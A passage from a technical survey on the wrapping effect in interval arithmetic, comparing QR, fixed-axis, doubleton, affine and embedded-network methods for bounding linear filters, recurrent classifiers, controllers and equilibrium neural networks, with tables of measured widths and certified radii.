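| Output | Exact width | Plain boxes | QR method |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₅ | 0.37 | 2.23 | 0.79 |
| x₁₀ | 0.24 | 117 | 0.42 |
| x₁₅ | 0.45 | 6,158 | 2.93 |
| x₂₀ | 0.38 | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 0.78 |
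| x₃₀ | 0.46 | 8.9 × 10⁸ | 0.81 |

In the long run, the QR width oscillates between about 0.7 and 12, and the multiples of ten happen to fall near its low points. The exact width tends to 0.56. A width of 12 is poor for an output of 14, and the ad hoc method of bounding ten steps at once gives much smaller widths of about 0.7 and 1.2 for the two state coordinates. Even the parallelepiped method does better than QR here, with a width that peaks at about 3.4, because the filter's two eigenvalues have the same magnitude and so Bₙ never degenerates.

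The blunting method of Berz and Makino is a compromise between the two methods. It starts from the parallelepiped's axes and adds a multiple ε of the perpendicular ones, just enough to keep the matrix invertible. Nedialkov, Jackson and Neher (2016), in *On the Blunting Method in Verified Integration of ODEs*, prove that blunting and QR behave alike in the long run when the eigenvalues have distinct magnitudes. In their experiments, neither method was better overall. Blunting with a small ε spread errors much less than QR on a three-dimensional system with a dominant complex pair, which fits the result for the filter. On another matrix, small values of ε made the axes almost parallel and the errors thousands of times larger. They also cite an example by Kühn in which the QR method itself fails badly.

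### Revol's comparison

Lohner's method refactors at every step, so n steps in dimension d take O(nd³) operations. Revol asked whether one well-chosen set of axes could be enough. Factoring A once and keeping the same orthogonal matrix B throughout takes O(d³ + nd²) operations. She tried three choices of B. One is the Q in A = QR. The other two come from the singular value decomposition A = UΣVᵀ, which splits A into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation or reflection. With U, one axis lies along the direction in which A stretches the most.

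Fixed axes work perfectly when A has perpendicular eigenvectors and the axes coincide with them, but they don't help with rotation. If A is the 45° rotation scaled by 0.9, then QᵀAQ = A, and the box grows just as before.

Revol compared these choices with Lohner's method in the same tests as the k-step method and affine arithmetic. She varied the condition number from roughly 10² to 10¹⁰, and in half of the tests the entries ranged in size over ten orders of magnitude. The table gives the range of run times in seconds over the four kinds of matrix.

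| Method | Dimension 10 | Dimension 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain boxes | 0.008–0.009 | 0.014–0.016 |
| Every k-th step | 0.002–0.005 | 0.005–0.007 |
| Fixed axes, Q | 0.016 | 0.036–0.158 |
| Fixed axes, U | 0.016–0.017 | 0.042–0.044 |
| Fixed axes, V | 0.015–0.033 | 0.039–0.064 |
| Lohner's QR | 0.016–0.018 | 0.061–0.080 |
| Affine arithmetic | 8.2–8.8 | 71–77 |

In dimension 100, Lohner's method took four to six times as long as plain boxes, although the operation counts suggest a factor nearer 100. Revol was surprised that the overhead was so small. The bounds were disappointing, because the radii from plain boxes, fixed axes and Lohner's method all grew rapidly after 30 or 40 iterations in dimension 10 and after 40 or 50 in dimension 100. The radii diverged sooner when entries were poorly scaled.

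Among the methods that diverged, plain boxes did best on well-conditioned, well-scaled matrices, and Lohner's method did best on ill-conditioned ones. The axes from the singular value decomposition helped with badly scaled matrices, mainly in the first iterations. Revol recommends rescaling A, then running plain boxes and Lohner's method side by side. Both give sound bounds, so a program can also intersect the two boxes at each step.

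For a stable matrix, the widths in Lohner's method should stay bounded in exact arithmetic, so their divergence needs an explanation. Part of the growth may be temporary, because the power of n that multiplies the geometric decay can be as high as 99 in dimension 100, and the widths could climb for a long time before they fall. Revol attributes some of the trouble with fixed axes to the extra interval operations they require.

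The algorithm as she prints it also has a discrepancy. It factors RₙQₙ and takes the resulting orthogonal matrix as the next set of axes, but that matrix is only the rotation from the old axes to the new ones. The correct axes are the product of all the rotations so far, which can be found by factoring AQₙ. In the filter example, the second rotation is about 29°, while Q₂ combines it with the quarter turn before it. When the eigenvalues have distinct magnitudes, the successive rotations shrink toward zero, so the printed version gradually returns to the original axes and to growth governed by |A|. If the program follows the printed formula, its curves are weak evidence about Lohner's method.

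The width bound has a similar problem. With κ for the condition number of the matrix of eigenvectors and w for width, Revol gives

w(xₙ) ≤ κρ(A)ⁿ w(x₀) + [(κρ(A)ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) / (κρ(A) − 1)] w(b) + b

and credits it to Nedialkov and Jackson, in *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*. This cannot be right as it stands. For κ = 2 and ρ(A) = 0.9, the middle term tends to −1.25 w(b), so the total width would eventually be negative even if the final b means w(b). The first term fails on the filter, where κ is about 6.2. If only the second coordinate starts with a width, equal to 1, and b is known, the formula allows at most 2.8 after 15 steps, but the QR recursion gives about 9 for the newest output.

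Nedialkov and Jackson's summary is more cautious. For eigenvalues of distinct magnitude, they find a bound on the QR method's error that is not much larger than the bound for an ordinary, unverified solver. For complex pairs they rely on examples, in which the error is normally not much larger either. The filter is an exception, with a factor of 20. One part of Revol's comparison still holds, because the QR method's growth does not involve κ to the power n, whereas her bounds for fixed axes do.

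### Doubletons

Neural networks add two complications, since the layers can have different widths and an activation function interrupts the linear maps. Krukowski and colleagues adapted Lohner's coordinates to both by using doubletons, sets of the form

x + Cr + Qq, with r and q in fixed-size boxes around zero.

In the first linear part, the vector r holds the original input perturbations, and C records how the current layer depends on them. In the second, the vector q holds the errors accumulated during the computation, in axes given by Q. The method applies Lohner's idea only to the second part and never wraps the first.

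An affine layer that sends z to Lz + x₀ changes x to Lx + x₀, C to LC and Q to LQ. This update is exact for L of any shape. In a network made only of affine layers, these coordinates would therefore give exact intervals for each output at any depth, without the exponential growth that Krukowski and colleagues calculated for random orthogonal layers.

ReLU needs no approximation when a unit's range lies on one side of zero, because it is then either the identity or zero. When the range [l, u] contains zero, the method replaces ReLU with a straight line and adds an error term that covers the difference. For affine arithmetic, Krukowski and colleagues take the line that rises from 0 at l to τu at u, where τ = u/(u − l), and shift it so that the largest errors above and below it are equal. The line has slope τ², and the error has radius τ(1 + τ)|l|/2. This τ, which they found by experiment, is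 a fast choice that keeps the overestimate fairly small.

For the range [−1, 1], the line has slope 0.25 and the error has radius 0.375. The output range is [−0.25, 1], so for a single ReLU the more elaborate method gives a wider range than the [0, 1] from a plain interval. It can give a tighter range later, when the linear term it keeps, a quarter of the input, cancels against other terms.

Affine arithmetic gives each such error a new unknown, so the description grows from layer to layer. A doubleton instead absorbs the errors into Qq and keeps its size. Let L now be the linear part of the activation step and Δ the box of new errors. The program chooses new axes Q̃ and a matrix M with Q̃M = I, and sets

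q̃ = (MLQ)q + MΔ.

As in the QR method, it has to multiply out MLQ before applying it to the box. The paper offers several choices of axes:

- **Q̃ = LQ**, if that matrix is square and invertible. This is the parallelepiped method, with the same weakness.
- **The orthogonal factor of LQ.** This is Lohner's QR method.
- **The orthogonal factor after reordering the columns**, with the order depending on the widths in q and Δ.

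A hybrid uses the first option until LQ is close to singular, then switches to the third. This happens routinely in a ReLU network, because any unit that stays off over the whole set puts a row of zeros in LQ. The method also needs an adjustment when layer widths change. If the new dimension is at least as large as the old, the factorization supplies a full set of perpendicular axes. If it is smaller, the program factors only the leading square block of LQ and takes all the axes from that block.

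The program's interval library, CAPD, encloses every rounding error in an interval. The program approximates the final softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, by a linear function at the centre and bounds the error using the softmax's second derivatives.

### Measured widths on trained networks

Krukowski and colleagues tested the methods on four image datasets, CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers), and MNIST and Digits (both handwritten digits). They used a fully connected network with four hidden layers of 100 units for Digits, and the small convolutional network of Gowal and colleagues for the other datasets. For MNIST they also used the medium and large versions. They picked points close to a decision boundary by moving along line segments between images of different classes. They then placed a box of radius ε around each point and averaged the width of the widest output interval across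 the points.

Doubletons and affine arithmetic gave almost identical widths, and both were far tighter than IBP. On networks with ordinary training, IBP soon returned intervals of width 1, which are uninformative for a probability, while affine arithmetic still gave useful intervals at much larger ε. Training with IBP narrowed the gap. A larger training radius narrowed it further but made good accuracy harder to reach. The ranking was the same for Digits and SVHN images with half the pixels set to zero.

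To judge how loose the bounds still were, the experiments compared these widths with the range of outputs over 1,000 random points from each box. On a logarithmic scale, the widths from affine arithmetic were close to the width of this range. The comparison probably makes affine arithmetic look looser than it is, because random points almost never come near a corner of a high-dimensional box. For a sum of 784 inputs, one for each MNIST pixel, the true range is about 15 times as wide as the range over 1,000 random points.

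Doubletons were too slow for larger networks. Each step takes O(n³) operations, where n is the width of the widest hidden layer, and the computation took unacceptably long even for the small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Affine arithmetic was orders of magnitude faster on large networks, so Krukowski and colleagues recommend it over doubletons.

These results show that IBP is loose on networks not trained for it. They do not show how affine arithmetic ranks among modern verifiers, because they compare it only with IBP and doubletons, and they measure interval widths, not certified accuracies. Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, had already complained that the published tests of affine arithmetic compared it only with naive interval evaluation.

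### Repeating a single ReLU layer

All the networks in these experiments are feedforward and apply each layer once. A repeated layer is simpler in one respect, because its state always has the same dimension. The matrix C also has a new use, because a doubleton can keep an equilibrium model's reused input in r throughout. For a linear update zₙ₊₁ = Azₙ + Bx, C then follows Cₙ₊₁ = ACₙ + B and tends to (I − A)⁻¹B, which gives the exact range of the equilibrium.

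For the 45° rotation scaled by 0.9, this avoids the more than sixfold excess that comes from treating the input as new at each step. Lohner's coordinates alone cannot remove that excess. A recurrent classifier receives a new input with every frame, so its program must either add columns to C for each frame or move older frames into q, which causes some wrapping.

Activation functions are harder to handle. If no unit's range contains zero, the layer acts on the whole set as a single affine map, W with the rows of the inactive units set to zero, and the theory of the QR method applies. Each unit whose range contains zero adds an error proportional to the width of that range, and this error feeds into the next iteration.

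A rough calculation shows how serious this can be. Let W = sU, where U is a random orthogonal matrix of dimension 100 and s is below 1, and suppose that every unit has a range of about [−a, a]. Each ReLU adds an independent error of radius 0.375a. The rows of |W| sum to about 8s, so these errors alone give the units a radius of about 3sa at the next step. The widths therefore grow if s is above a third, even though affine arithmetic tracks every linear dependence exactly. IBP, under the same assumption, multiplies the radius by about 4s, since ReLU halves each interval, so its widths grow if s is above a quarter. When every unit's range crosses zero, affine arithmetic thus raises the limit on s only from about a quarter to a third, and its advantage over IBP depends on most units staying clearly on or clearly off.

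The success of Lohner's method with differential equations may not carry over to neural networks. Krukowski and colleagues point out that it works so well there partly because a short time step changes the state very little, so the map is close to the identity. A trained layer may not be close to the identity. An equilibrium model also needs a set that the update maps into itself, and checking whether one set contains another is harder when their axes differ than when both are boxes.

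## Recurrent classifiers verified through time

A recurrent classifier applies an activation function after every linear step. If that function is tanh, every coordinate of the hidden state stays within [−1, 1], so the boxes cannot grow without limit as they can in the linear filter, but they can still become too wide to be useful for verification.

### Boxes under tanh

With the update h′ = tanh(Wh), where W is again the 45° rotation scaled by 0.9, the true states still shrink to zero from every starting point because |tanh y| ≤ |y|.

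Each row of |W| sums to 1.273, so IBP turns a box of radius r around zero into one of radius tanh(1.273r). For small r, tanh is close to the identity and the box grows by about 27% per step, as under the |A| recursion. Tanh flattens for larger r, so the radii settle at about 0.73, the positive solution of r = tanh(1.273r). An initial box of radius 1 shrinks to this size, and one of radius 0.01 grows to it in about 30 steps.

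Suppose the correct class leads its rival by 0.5 + h₁ − h₂. The true lead tends to 0.5, but the lower bound from the box is 0.5 − 1.46 = −0.96, so the verifier cannot certify the class.

This example is a hard case because tanh is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1. At 2, the slope is only 0.07. If most units have outputs close to −1 or 1, the boxes can shrink even when ρ(|W|) is well above 1.

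ReLU has no upper limit, so its boxes can still grow forever. Suppose we apply ReLU to every output of Revol's filter. The true outputs are never negative, so ReLU doesn't change them. The lower end of the computed interval soon reaches zero and stays there, while the upper end grows by a factor of 1.8 per step, compared with 2.2 for the interval's width without ReLU.

### Linear bounds carried back to the inputs

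A recurrent network that reads m frames computes the same function as a feedforward network with m layers that share their weights. Rewriting it as that feedforward network is called unrolling. Ko and colleagues used unrolling in POPQORN, which they believed was the first method to give guaranteed robustness bounds for recurrent classifiers. They replaced each activation with a pair of straight lines, as earlier verifiers had done for feedforward networks.

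Let yₜ = Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ + b be the pre-activation at step t, the vector passed to the activation function.

1. For every unit at every step, find an interval [l, u] that contains its pre-activation.
2. Choose one line that lies above the activation function on that interval and one that lies below it.
3. Start from a logit and replace the activations with their lines, step by step, until only the inputs remain.

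The third part is called backward substitution. Suppose the logit is c·hₘ plus a constant and we want an upper bound. Where an entry of c is positive, we replace the unit's activation with its upper line, and where it is negative, with its lower line. The result is linear in yₘ, and therefore in hₘ₋₁ and xₘ. The coefficients of hₘ₋₁ are (c ⊙ α)W, where α holds the slopes of the chosen lines and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Treating these coefficients as the new c, we repeat the step until we reach the first frame. This leaves

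logit ≤ constant + g₁·x₁ + … + gₘ·xₘ.

When each frame varies within an ℓ∞ ball, the one-layer rule gives the largest value of each gₜ·xₜ. For perturbations of bounded Euclidean length, the rule uses the Euclidean length of gₜ instead of the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

The same procedure computes the intervals in the first part, with a pre-activation in place of the logit. The program works through the steps in order, and each new interval requires its own pass back to the first frame, so the number of substitutions grows with the square of the sequence length.

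In a purely linear network, both bounding lines coincide with the identity, so gₜ = cWᵐ⁻ᵗU. The program takes absolute values only after multiplying out the matrices, which avoids wrapping and makes the range exact for fresh inputs. Affine arithmetic and doubletons achieve the same effect by carrying the dependence forwards.

The remaining error comes from the gap between the two lines. A gap at one step widens the pre-activation intervals at the next, which moves the next pair of lines further apart. How quickly the error grows depends on the activation. For a ReLU unit with the interval [−a, a], the usual lines are y/2 and y/2 + a/2, so the gap is always a quarter of the interval's width. For tanh on the same interval, two parallel lines with the slope of tanh at ±a lie about 4a³/3 apart when a is small. Halving a small interval therefore cuts the tanh gap to about an eighth but the ReLU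 gap only to half, because tanh is nearly linear on narrow intervals around zero while ReLU still has a kink there.

The table shows the largest absolute value in any coordinate when these parallel lines are applied to the tanh rotation, starting from the square [−1, 1]².

| Step | True states | Linear bounds | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
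| 8 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

The linear bounds keep shrinking after step 8, because the gaps disappear faster than the intervals do.

### What POPQORN certified

POPQORN also covers long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which add a second state vector, the cell state c, and control it with gates:

cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ gₜ, hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ).

The gates f, i and o are sigmoid functions of the previous hidden state and the new frame, with values between 0 and 1, and g is a tanh function of the same quantities. The products are difficult to handle because no line in one variable can bound them. Ko and colleagues bound each product between two planes and search for good planes by gradient descent. The cell state also has no fixed limit, unlike the hidden state, which is bounded by tanh. Each step can add almost 1 to the cell state, so if it starts at zero, the best general limit after t steps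 is t.

The program uses bisection to find the certified radius, the largest ε at which the correct class still wins. The next table gives average radii for networks with 32 hidden units that read MNIST images in 4, 7 or 14 frames. The attack column gives the average size of perturbations that changed the classification, so the average true radius cannot be larger.

| Network | Frames | Certified ℓ∞ radius | Attack |
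|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.256 |
| Plain recurrent | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.242 |
| Plain recurrent | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.289 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.255 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.264 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.315 |

The certified radius falls by more than half between 4 and 14 frames, even though cutting an image into more frames does not enlarge the set of allowed ℓ∞ perturbations, since each pixel can still shift up or down by at most ε. Over the same range, the perturbations needed for the attacks to succeed get slightly larger, and an uncertified estimate of the true radius for the plain networks rises from 0.083 to 0.093. Each row is a separately trained network, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but looser bounds on longer sequences probably explain the drop in certified radius.

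In *DIFFRNN*, Mohammadinejad, Paulsen and colleagues (2020) report an experiment that nearly isolates the relaxation error. They subtracted the output of one recurrent network from that of an identical copy and used POPQORN to bound the difference, which is always zero. It could not prove any bound below 2.0. The two sets of coefficients would cancel exactly in a linear network, but here the subtraction pairs the upper line for a unit in one copy with the lower line for the same unit in the other, so the gap between the lines remains. Their tool bounds the difference between matching units directly and could prove any positive bound. They built it to check that a compressed network still behaves like the original, and report that it was on average 2.73 times as accurate as POPQORN on such tasks.

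Ko and colleagues also certified one frame at a time, holding the others fixed, to find which parts of a sequence matter most. In a question classifier, the three words with the smallest certified radii included "name" in a question about an entity and "mountain" in a question about a location. For digits drawn as pen strokes, later points tended to have larger radii, which Ko and colleagues attribute to those points' smaller influence on the overall shape. The method could also produce part of that pattern, since a change to an early point passes through more relaxed activations before it reaches the output.

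On a server with 16 GPUs, certifying 1,000 samples on LSTMs took about four hours with 4 frames and a day with 14. Most of the other experiments took about ten hours on a single GPU.

### Splitting the units that cross zero

If most of the error comes from ReLU units whose intervals contain zero, a verifier can remove it from chosen units by splitting their intervals at zero. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, start with POPQORN's bounds and split units only when those bounds fail to certify a sample. For a unit with the interval [l, u], one branch assumes [0, u] and the other [l, 0], so ReLU needs no approximation for that unit in either branch. In each branch, the program recomputes the intervals for all later steps and then repeats the backward pass. Every allowed input belongs to at least one branch, so the sample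 is certified if both branches succeed. If one fails, the program splits another unit within it.

Their example has two time steps and ε = 0.05, with made-up numbers. Unit 2 has the interval [−0.04, 0.09] at step 1, and unit 4 has [−0.02, 0.05] at step 2. The first bounds guarantee only 0.18 for the correct logit and allow 0.21 for its strongest rival, so certification fails by 0.03. Splitting unit 2 at step 1 gives these results:

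| Branch | Lower bound, correct class | Upper bound, strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| No split | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Unit 2 in [0, 0.09] | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Unit 2 in [−0.04, 0] | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Both branches succeed, and unit 4 never needs a split. Lin and Hong choose unit 2 because an error at step 1 passes through the recurrence before it reaches the output. Unit 2's gap is also twice as large, 0.028 compared with 0.014, so the example does not separate the effect of timing from the effect of gap size.

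Splitting k units in every branch produces 2ᵏ cases, so the program splits only a few. It chooses them by SHAP attribution, which divides a model's output among the quantities that contributed to it. A gradient-based version scores every hidden unit at every step by its contribution to the correct class's logit, and the program keeps the five highest-scoring units whose intervals cross zero. It splits these in time order so that early splits can tighten later intervals. Splitting all five in every branch takes 31 splits, which is the limit per configuration.

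A unit with a high SHAP score strongly affects the logit, but it can still have a narrow gap between its bounding lines and so contribute little relaxation error. Lin and Hong do not compare their ranking with a simpler one, such as choosing the units with the widest gaps or choosing at random, so their results are stronger evidence for splitting than for choosing units by SHAP score.

The formulas as printed also have a weakness. The branch condition changes the intervals, but the final bound still ranges over the whole input ball, including inputs that belong to the other branch. Suppose the correct class leads by ReLU(y) + 0.02, with y in [−0.04, 0.09]. The true lead is never below 0.02. Without a split, the lower line gives a lower bound of −0.008. In the positive branch ReLU(y) becomes y, and minimizing over the whole ball gives −0.02, which is worse. Minimizing only over inputs with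 y ≥ 0 would give the correct 0.02. Lin and Hong argue that their choice of split point never loosens the abstraction, but their argument concerns the area between the lines, not the final margin.

### How many samples the splits recovered

The experiments used plain recurrent networks with 16 to 128 hidden units. CIFAR-10 images became sequences of 8 to 32 steps, and the MNIST pen strokes had 30 to 45 steps. For the first 50 samples of each dataset, Lin and Hong raised the allowed Euclidean perturbation per step from 0.005 to 0.1 in increments of 0.001. They tried splitting at the first radius where the unsplit bounds failed, and counted a sample as recovered if the split bounds certified it at that radius.

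The table gives the number of recovered samples for three hidden sizes. In all but three configurations, all 50 samples failed the unsplit bounds at some radius. The three exceptions are ReLU networks. With 8 steps, 43 samples failed at size 16 and 47 at size 32, and with 12 steps, 47 failed at size 16.

| Data, steps | ReLU, 16 | ReLU, 32 | ReLU, 64 | tanh, 16 | tanh, 32 | tanh, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
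| CIFAR-10, 8 | 24 | 33 | 32 | 35 | 28 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, 12 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 34 | 27 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10, 24 | 16 | 19 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 | 18 | 17 | 12 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Strokes, 30 | 20 | 24 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 9 |
| Strokes, 35 | 15 | 17 | 6 | 21 | 11 | 4 |
| Strokes, 40 | 13 | 17 | 7 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Strokes, 45 | 5 | 11 | 3 | 16 | 9 | 6 |

Across these sizes, splitting recovered 63% of the failed CIFAR-10 samples at 8 steps and 26% at 32 steps. Of the failed stroke samples, it recovered 37% at 30 steps and 17% at 45. With 128 hidden units, splitting recovered at most 6 of the 50 stroke samples in any configuration. A fixed number of splits removes a smaller part of the total error when a sequence has more steps or a step has more units.

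A recovered sample passed at the first radius where the unsplit bounds failed, so its certified radius may have grown by only 0.001. These figures are therefore not certification rates, and the paper does not report the share of samples certified at a fixed radius. The figures also do not exclude samples that the network misclassifies. Each network was trained only once, so small differences between neighbouring cells mean little.

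Splitting always took longer than computing the bounds once, and both became slower as sequences got longer. The overhead was higher for tanh because each branch needs new lines to bound the curve, whereas a split ReLU unit needs none. Computing the SHAP scores also took longer on longer sequences, but the program does this only once per sample, and verifying the branches took more time.

For LSTMs, the program splits sigmoid and tanh intervals at the point that leaves the smallest area between the curve and its bounding lines. Lin and Hong tested this on MNIST with 4 to 32 hidden units. Across all sizes, splitting recovered 112 of the 176 failed samples at 2 steps, but 42 of 200 at 7 steps. The unsplit bounds also weakened as sequences grew longer. With 32 units, they certified 34 of the 50 samples at every radius up to 0.1 for one step, and none for four or more. POPQORN had already handled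 14-step LSTMs in 2019, so these results improve the bounds on short sequences but do not extend the method to longer ones.

### A controller followed for 1,000 steps

Every frame adds new uncertainty in the classifiers. But a simulated controller can start from a state known almost exactly and receive no further input, so any growth in its intervals comes from repeating the update. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, looked for starting states from which a controller performs badly for a long time, then ran the simulator in interval arithmetic to prove that rounding did not cause this behaviour.

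Their longest pendulum run covers 1,000 steps. The controller, which has to swing a pendulum up and balance it, is a short formula fitted to a trained neural network and then tuned further. Following the run to the end required at least 163 bits of precision, compared with the 53 in ordinary double precision. Each doubling of an interval's width uses up one bit, so if the run used nearly all its bits, the intervals grew by about 12% per step on average. At that rate, double precision would have lasted about 325 steps.

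Some of the growth is real, because the run starts within 0.001 of hanging straight down, and near that position this controller pushes the pendulum away from rest, so neighbouring states separate. The rest is due to interval arithmetic. With a time step of 0.0125, the shortest in the paper's tests of this controller, true states near the upright position draw together by about 3% per step in a linear approximation. Plain interval arithmetic instead widens the intervals by about 13% per step, because it loses the cancellation between gravity and the control force, and between the pendulum's velocity and the damping. Extra precision makes the first interval smaller without changing this rate, so twice as many steps need roughly twice as many bits.

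For neural controllers, Cyranka and colleagues used a harder task, swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart. They followed a network with 25 neurons for 2,000 steps. For a network with hidden layers of 400 and 300 neurons, they could not compute rigorous penalties along the bad trajectories. They attribute this to the wrapping effect, made worse by the network's width and the length of the run.

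They could still prove that the large network has periodic orbits, meaning motions that repeat exactly after m steps. For this they treated all m states as one unknown vector X and wrote the orbit as a system G(X) = 0, with one block of equations per step. Given an approximate orbit X̄ and an approximate inverse A of the derivative of G there, they considered the map

T(X) = X − A G(X).

The program checks in interval arithmetic that T maps a small ball around X̄ into itself and brings its points closer together. If so, the ball contains exactly one solution, which is a true orbit. The program evaluates each simulation step once on a small set of states and never passes an enclosure from one step to the next. It also multiplies by A before taking absolute values, so effects from different steps can cancel. The proofs cover orbits of 69 to 141 steps, with a time step that was allowed to differ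 slightly from the intended one. Each point on a periodic orbit is a fixed point of the m-step map, so these proofs are directly about fixed points.

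## An embedded network that computes the limiting box

For the equilibrium model z = ReLU(−0.5z + x) with x in [1, 2], IBP converges to the box [0, 2], although the equilibria fill only [2/3, 4/3]. The excess comes from the negative weight. IBP bounds the next state from below using the highest current state, and from above using the lowest, so the limiting ends l and u satisfy

l = ReLU(−0.5u + 1), u = ReLU(−0.5l + 2).

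Jafarpour and colleagues pair each end with itself instead:

l = ReLU(−0.5l + 1), u = ReLU(−0.5u + 2).

The solution, l = 2/3 and u = 4/3, is the exact range. With one unit, the method always gives the exact range, because each bound is the equilibrium for an extreme input. With several units, the method treats the diagonal entries of W this way, since they are the weights from each unit to itself.

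### Why the diagonal keeps its sign

Suppose that the state moves continuously towards its equilibrium according to

dz/dt = −z + σ(Wz + Ux + b).

A state inside a box can leave through the lower face of coordinate i only by first reaching zᵢ = lᵢ. At that point zᵢ is fixed, and only the other coordinates can vary within their intervals. To show that the state cannot cross the face, it is enough to take the worst case over those other coordinates, with Wᵢᵢlᵢ as the unit's own contribution. Plain IBP has the stricter requirement that a full undamped update from any state in the box lands back inside it.

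To write this for a whole layer, split W into three parts, W = D + F⁺ + F⁻. D is the diagonal, with its signs, F⁺ contains the positive off-diagonal entries and F⁻ the negative ones. Let x₀ be the centre of the input box and q the radius vector of Ux, which is ε times the row sums of |U|. The two ends of the box then solve

l = σ((D + F⁺)l + F⁻u + Ux₀ + b − q),

u = σ((D + F⁺)u + F⁻l + Ux₀ + b + q).

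This embedded network is an equilibrium model with twice as many units, whose input is a box and whose hidden state is the pair (l, u). Plain IBP has the same form but also moves the negative diagonal entries of W into F⁻, so the two methods coincide when W has none.

The construction comes from the theory of mixed monotone systems, in which each rate of change may increase with some variables and decrease with others. It replaces the system with a larger one that separates the increasing and decreasing influences. Such a larger system exists for every Lipschitz map, but a closed formula for it is usually hard to find. Implicit networks have a closed formula because their activation functions are nondecreasing, so the sign of each weight determines the direction of its influence.

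### What the centres and radii see

Write c = (u + l)/2 for the centre and r = (u − l)/2 for the radius. Adding and subtracting the arguments of σ in the two equations gives a pre-activation box with

centre Wc + Ux₀ + b and radius Mr + q, where M = D + |F|.

F is the off-diagonal part of W, so M has the entries Wᵢᵢ on its diagonal and |Wᵢⱼ| elsewhere. The centres follow the original network, as in plain IBP, but the radii follow M instead of |W|.

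If ReLU clips nothing in the limiting box, the radius satisfies r = Mr + q, so r = (I − M)⁻¹q. A strongly negative diagonal makes I − M large and the box small, whereas under plain IBP the same diagonal would increase the radii.

### The convergence theorem

The embedded equations need a solution, and a program needs a way to find it. The condition of Jafarpour and colleagues uses the matrix measure for the maximum norm, with a positive weight ηᵢ for each coordinate:

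μ(W) = the largest value over i of Wᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (ηⱼ/ηᵢ)|Wᵢⱼ|.

Choosing the weights amounts to rescaling the coordinates. Suppose that μ(W) < 1 for some choice. Let d be the size of the most negative diagonal entry of W, or zero if there is none, and take any step size α with

0 < α ≤ α* = 1/(1 + d).

The program repeats the averaged iteration, in which each new value of l is (1 − α) times the old one plus α times the right-hand side of its equation, and likewise for u. According to the theorem, this iteration converges from every starting pair to one and the same box, and the box contains the equilibrium for every allowed input. Each step shrinks the distance between two pairs at least by the factor

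1 − α(1 − μ⁺), where μ⁺ is μ(W) or zero, whichever is larger.

The largest allowed step gives the best guaranteed factor, 1 − (1 − μ⁺)/(1 + d). (The 2021 statement also admits α = 0, at which nothing moves. The restatement of 2022 excludes it.)

The proof is a row sum. Take all weights equal, for simplicity. Between two arguments, an activation changes by some fraction θ of the change in its input, with θ between 0 and 1. When two embedded states differ, the difference in coordinate i therefore carries over to the next step with coefficient 1 − α + αθWᵢᵢ, and the other coordinates contribute coefficients whose absolute values add up to αθ Σ|Wᵢⱼ|. The limit on α keeps the first coefficient from going negative, so it needs no absolute value, and the total is

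1 − α + αθ(Wᵢᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|) ≤ 1 − α + αμ⁺.

Splitting the off-diagonal entries between l and u does not change this sum, so the doubled network converges under the same condition as the original. If a negative diagonal entry were also moved between l and u, as in plain IBP, |Wᵢᵢ| would replace Wᵢᵢ and the argument would no longer hold.

Soundness uses the same limit on α. Under this limit, coordinate i of the averaged update (1 − α)z + ασ(Wz + Ux + b) is nondecreasing in zᵢ and monotone in every other variable. Its smallest value over a box therefore occurs at a corner, which is the corner the embedded network evaluates. One averaged step of the embedded network is IBP applied to the averaged update as a single function. So for any allowed x, if the original network's averaged iteration starts inside the first box, it stays inside the current box at every step. This iteration contracts by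 the same factor and converges to z⋆(x), which therefore lies in the limiting box.

The gain comes from combining the two occurrences of zᵢ before bounding them. Averaging alone gives no gain, because if a program bounds z and σ(Wz + Ux + b) separately and then averages the two boxes, every interval fixed point of that procedure is also one of plain IBP. The averaging here takes place outside the activation, whereas forward-backward splitting averages inside it, but both have the same equilibria.

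A program has to stop after finitely many steps, and a box that has not yet reached the limit may exclude some equilibria. The distance to the limit is at most k/(1 − k) times the size of the last change, where k is the contraction factor, so widening the box by that amount makes it sound in exact arithmetic.

### One layer in numbers

The two-dimensional layer of Müller and colleagues, which plain iteration could not solve, uses ReLU and has W with rows (−4, −1) and (1, −4), U with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and b = 0. Its output is z₁ − z₂, and a positive output means class 1. At x = (0.2, 0.5), the equilibrium is (0.1231, 0.0846) and the output is 0.0385. If each input varies by up to ε = 0.05, the entries of Ux lie in the ranges 0.7 ± 0.1 and 0.3 ± 0.1.

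For this layer, μ(W) = −4 + 1 = −3 with equal weights, and d = 4, so the largest allowed step is α* = 0.2. The table compares undamped IBP with the embedded network at this step size, both starting from the single state zero.

| Step | Plain IBP, z₁ | Plain IBP, z₂ | Embedded, z₁ | Embedded, z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.6, 0.8] | [0.2, 0.4] | [0.120, 0.160] | [0.040, 0.080] |
| 2 | [0, 0] | [0, 0.4] | [0.104, 0.152] | [0.064, 0.112] |
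| 3 | [0.2, 0.8] | [0, 0.4] | [0.098, 0.147] | [0.061, 0.110] |
| 4 | [0, 0] | [0, 1.2] | [0.098, 0.148] | [0.060, 0.109] |
| 6 | [0, 0.8] | [0, 1.2] | [0.098, 0.148] | [0.060, 0.110] |

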